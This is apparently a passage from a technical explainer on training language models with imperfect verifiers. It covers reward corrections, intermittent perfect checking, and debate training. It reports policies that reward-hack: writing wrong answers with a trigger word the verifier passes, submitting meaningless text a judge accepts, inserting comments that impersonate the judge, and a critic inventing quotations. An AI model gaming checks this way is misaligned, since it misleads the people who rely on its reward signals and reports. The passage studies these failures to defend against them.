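The forward correction did best with all four models. Simply rechecking rejections did worse than the rules alone with three of them, which seems to contradict the TinyV results. The choice of problems may explain this. Cai and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a collection whose answers Xu, Li and colleagues describe as easy to check. The rules would have wrongly rejected few answers there, so TinyV had few mistakes to correct but could still accept wrong answers.

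It is less clear why the forward correction helps. Under random errors, right answers already score J higher than wrong ones on average without the correction, and the forward weights produce the same average gap. The correction therefore doesn't change the direction of the average update, and Egashira and colleagues describe it as effectively a change in learning rate. The gain may come from bypassing GRPO's normalisation, or from weighting fails four times as heavily as passes. The exact value of the assumed false-negative rate doesn't seem to matter much for the forward correction. When the true rate was 20%, accuracy hardly changed as the assumed rate varied from 10% to 30%. The backward correction did worse when the assumed rates were too high.

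### When errors follow the policy's own mistakes

Both corrections assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that 10% of wrong answers contain the word "python" and those are the only wrong answers the verifier passes. The false-positive rate is still 10%, so the corrections use the same numbers as before.

| Kind of answer | Average after backward correction | Average after forward correction |
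|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong, contains "python" | 1.29 | +0.2 |
| Wrong, without "python" | −0.14 | −0.8 |

Wrong answers still get the intended reward on average, but the exploit now gets a higher reward than a right answer. The policy can learn to write only the wrong answers that pass, and neither formula distinguishes them from the rest.

The same happens if the answer key contains a mistake that the policy often makes. On that question, the common wrong answer always passes and the right one always fails, so the correction gives the wrong answer 1.29 and the right one −0.14. The update then points the wrong way, even if the error rates averaged over all questions look moderate. Gupta and Joshi report that training entirely on a model's own wrong answers as labels lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points.

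Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier's real errors can depend on the response, and they tested one such case. Their simulated verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in other formats, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Average accuracy was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction, and 31.9% with the forward correction. However, the simulation chose which verdicts to flip by hashing the question and response, so the false positives had no pattern for the policy to learn. Uncorrected training also lowered accuracy, which is odd because J was at least 0.35. Part of the improvement may therefore come from other effects of the correction.

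### Occasional use of a perfect checker

In arithmetic experiments with exploitable verifier errors, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. In most cases, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to delay learning rather than let it plateau. The "python" error still caused a collapse at that rate, only slightly later, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step.

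The average reward for the exploit may explain the difference. A wrong answer containing "python" earns 0.9 on average if the perfect verifier scores one step in ten, and 0.5 if it scores every other step. The models also didn't exploit the rule in the earlier test where it fired only half the time. Each step used 256 responses and training lasted 500 steps, so checking one step in ten takes 12,800 perfect verdicts, and checking every other step takes 64,000. Few developers could pay people to provide that many.

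In most cases, the policies kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Nearly every response then passed the faulty verifier, so nearly all the useful training signal came from the perfect verifier.

### A better judge can also be fooled

Real pipelines rarely have a perfect checker, and a judge's average accuracy may overstate how well it handles the cases a pipeline sends it, because doubtful cases are often hard. Gupta and Joshi report that general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

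The policy may also find text that fools the judge. In one study, researchers searched for such text in the judges' own output distributions and raised the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This is an upper bound, and more realistic additions to an answer produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

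Escalation can even make an exploit more rewarding. If the judge is easier to fool than the first scorer, the policy gets more reward by writing responses that will be escalated. This happened in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where the policy came to submit meaningless text that the rules rejected and the judge then accepted.

### Giving the judge more evidence

A pipeline can also keep the same judge and give it more information. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One policy, given different prompts, writes a solution to a mathematics problem and then acts as a critic, arguing that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The critique might point out a skipped step that the judge would have missed alone.

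The judge votes eight times. The solution's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes favour the solution, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. If the votes split evenly, each side earns 0.5. Neither side wins by default, and the case doesn't go to another judge. In preliminary experiments, versions that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic.

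The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with a perfect answer checker, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the perfect checker.

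Debate made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Part of this stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on the critic.

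A second round of argument helped a weakened judge but not the normal one. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Adding a rebuttal from the solver then made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

The critic can mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept training stable but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to dispute ambiguous wording in the problem. This rarely won a majority of the votes but sometimes won a fraction of them, so the critic was rewarded for creating doubt. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations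 from the solution.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a dishonest critic is acceptable if the solver still learns to answer correctly, because developers discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. But they worry that the limits needed to control the critic may stop it from raising valid objections.

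Good evidence doesn't always persuade the judge either. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but made slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict. They suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy. All of these experiments used competition-style mathematics, and they expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective questions.
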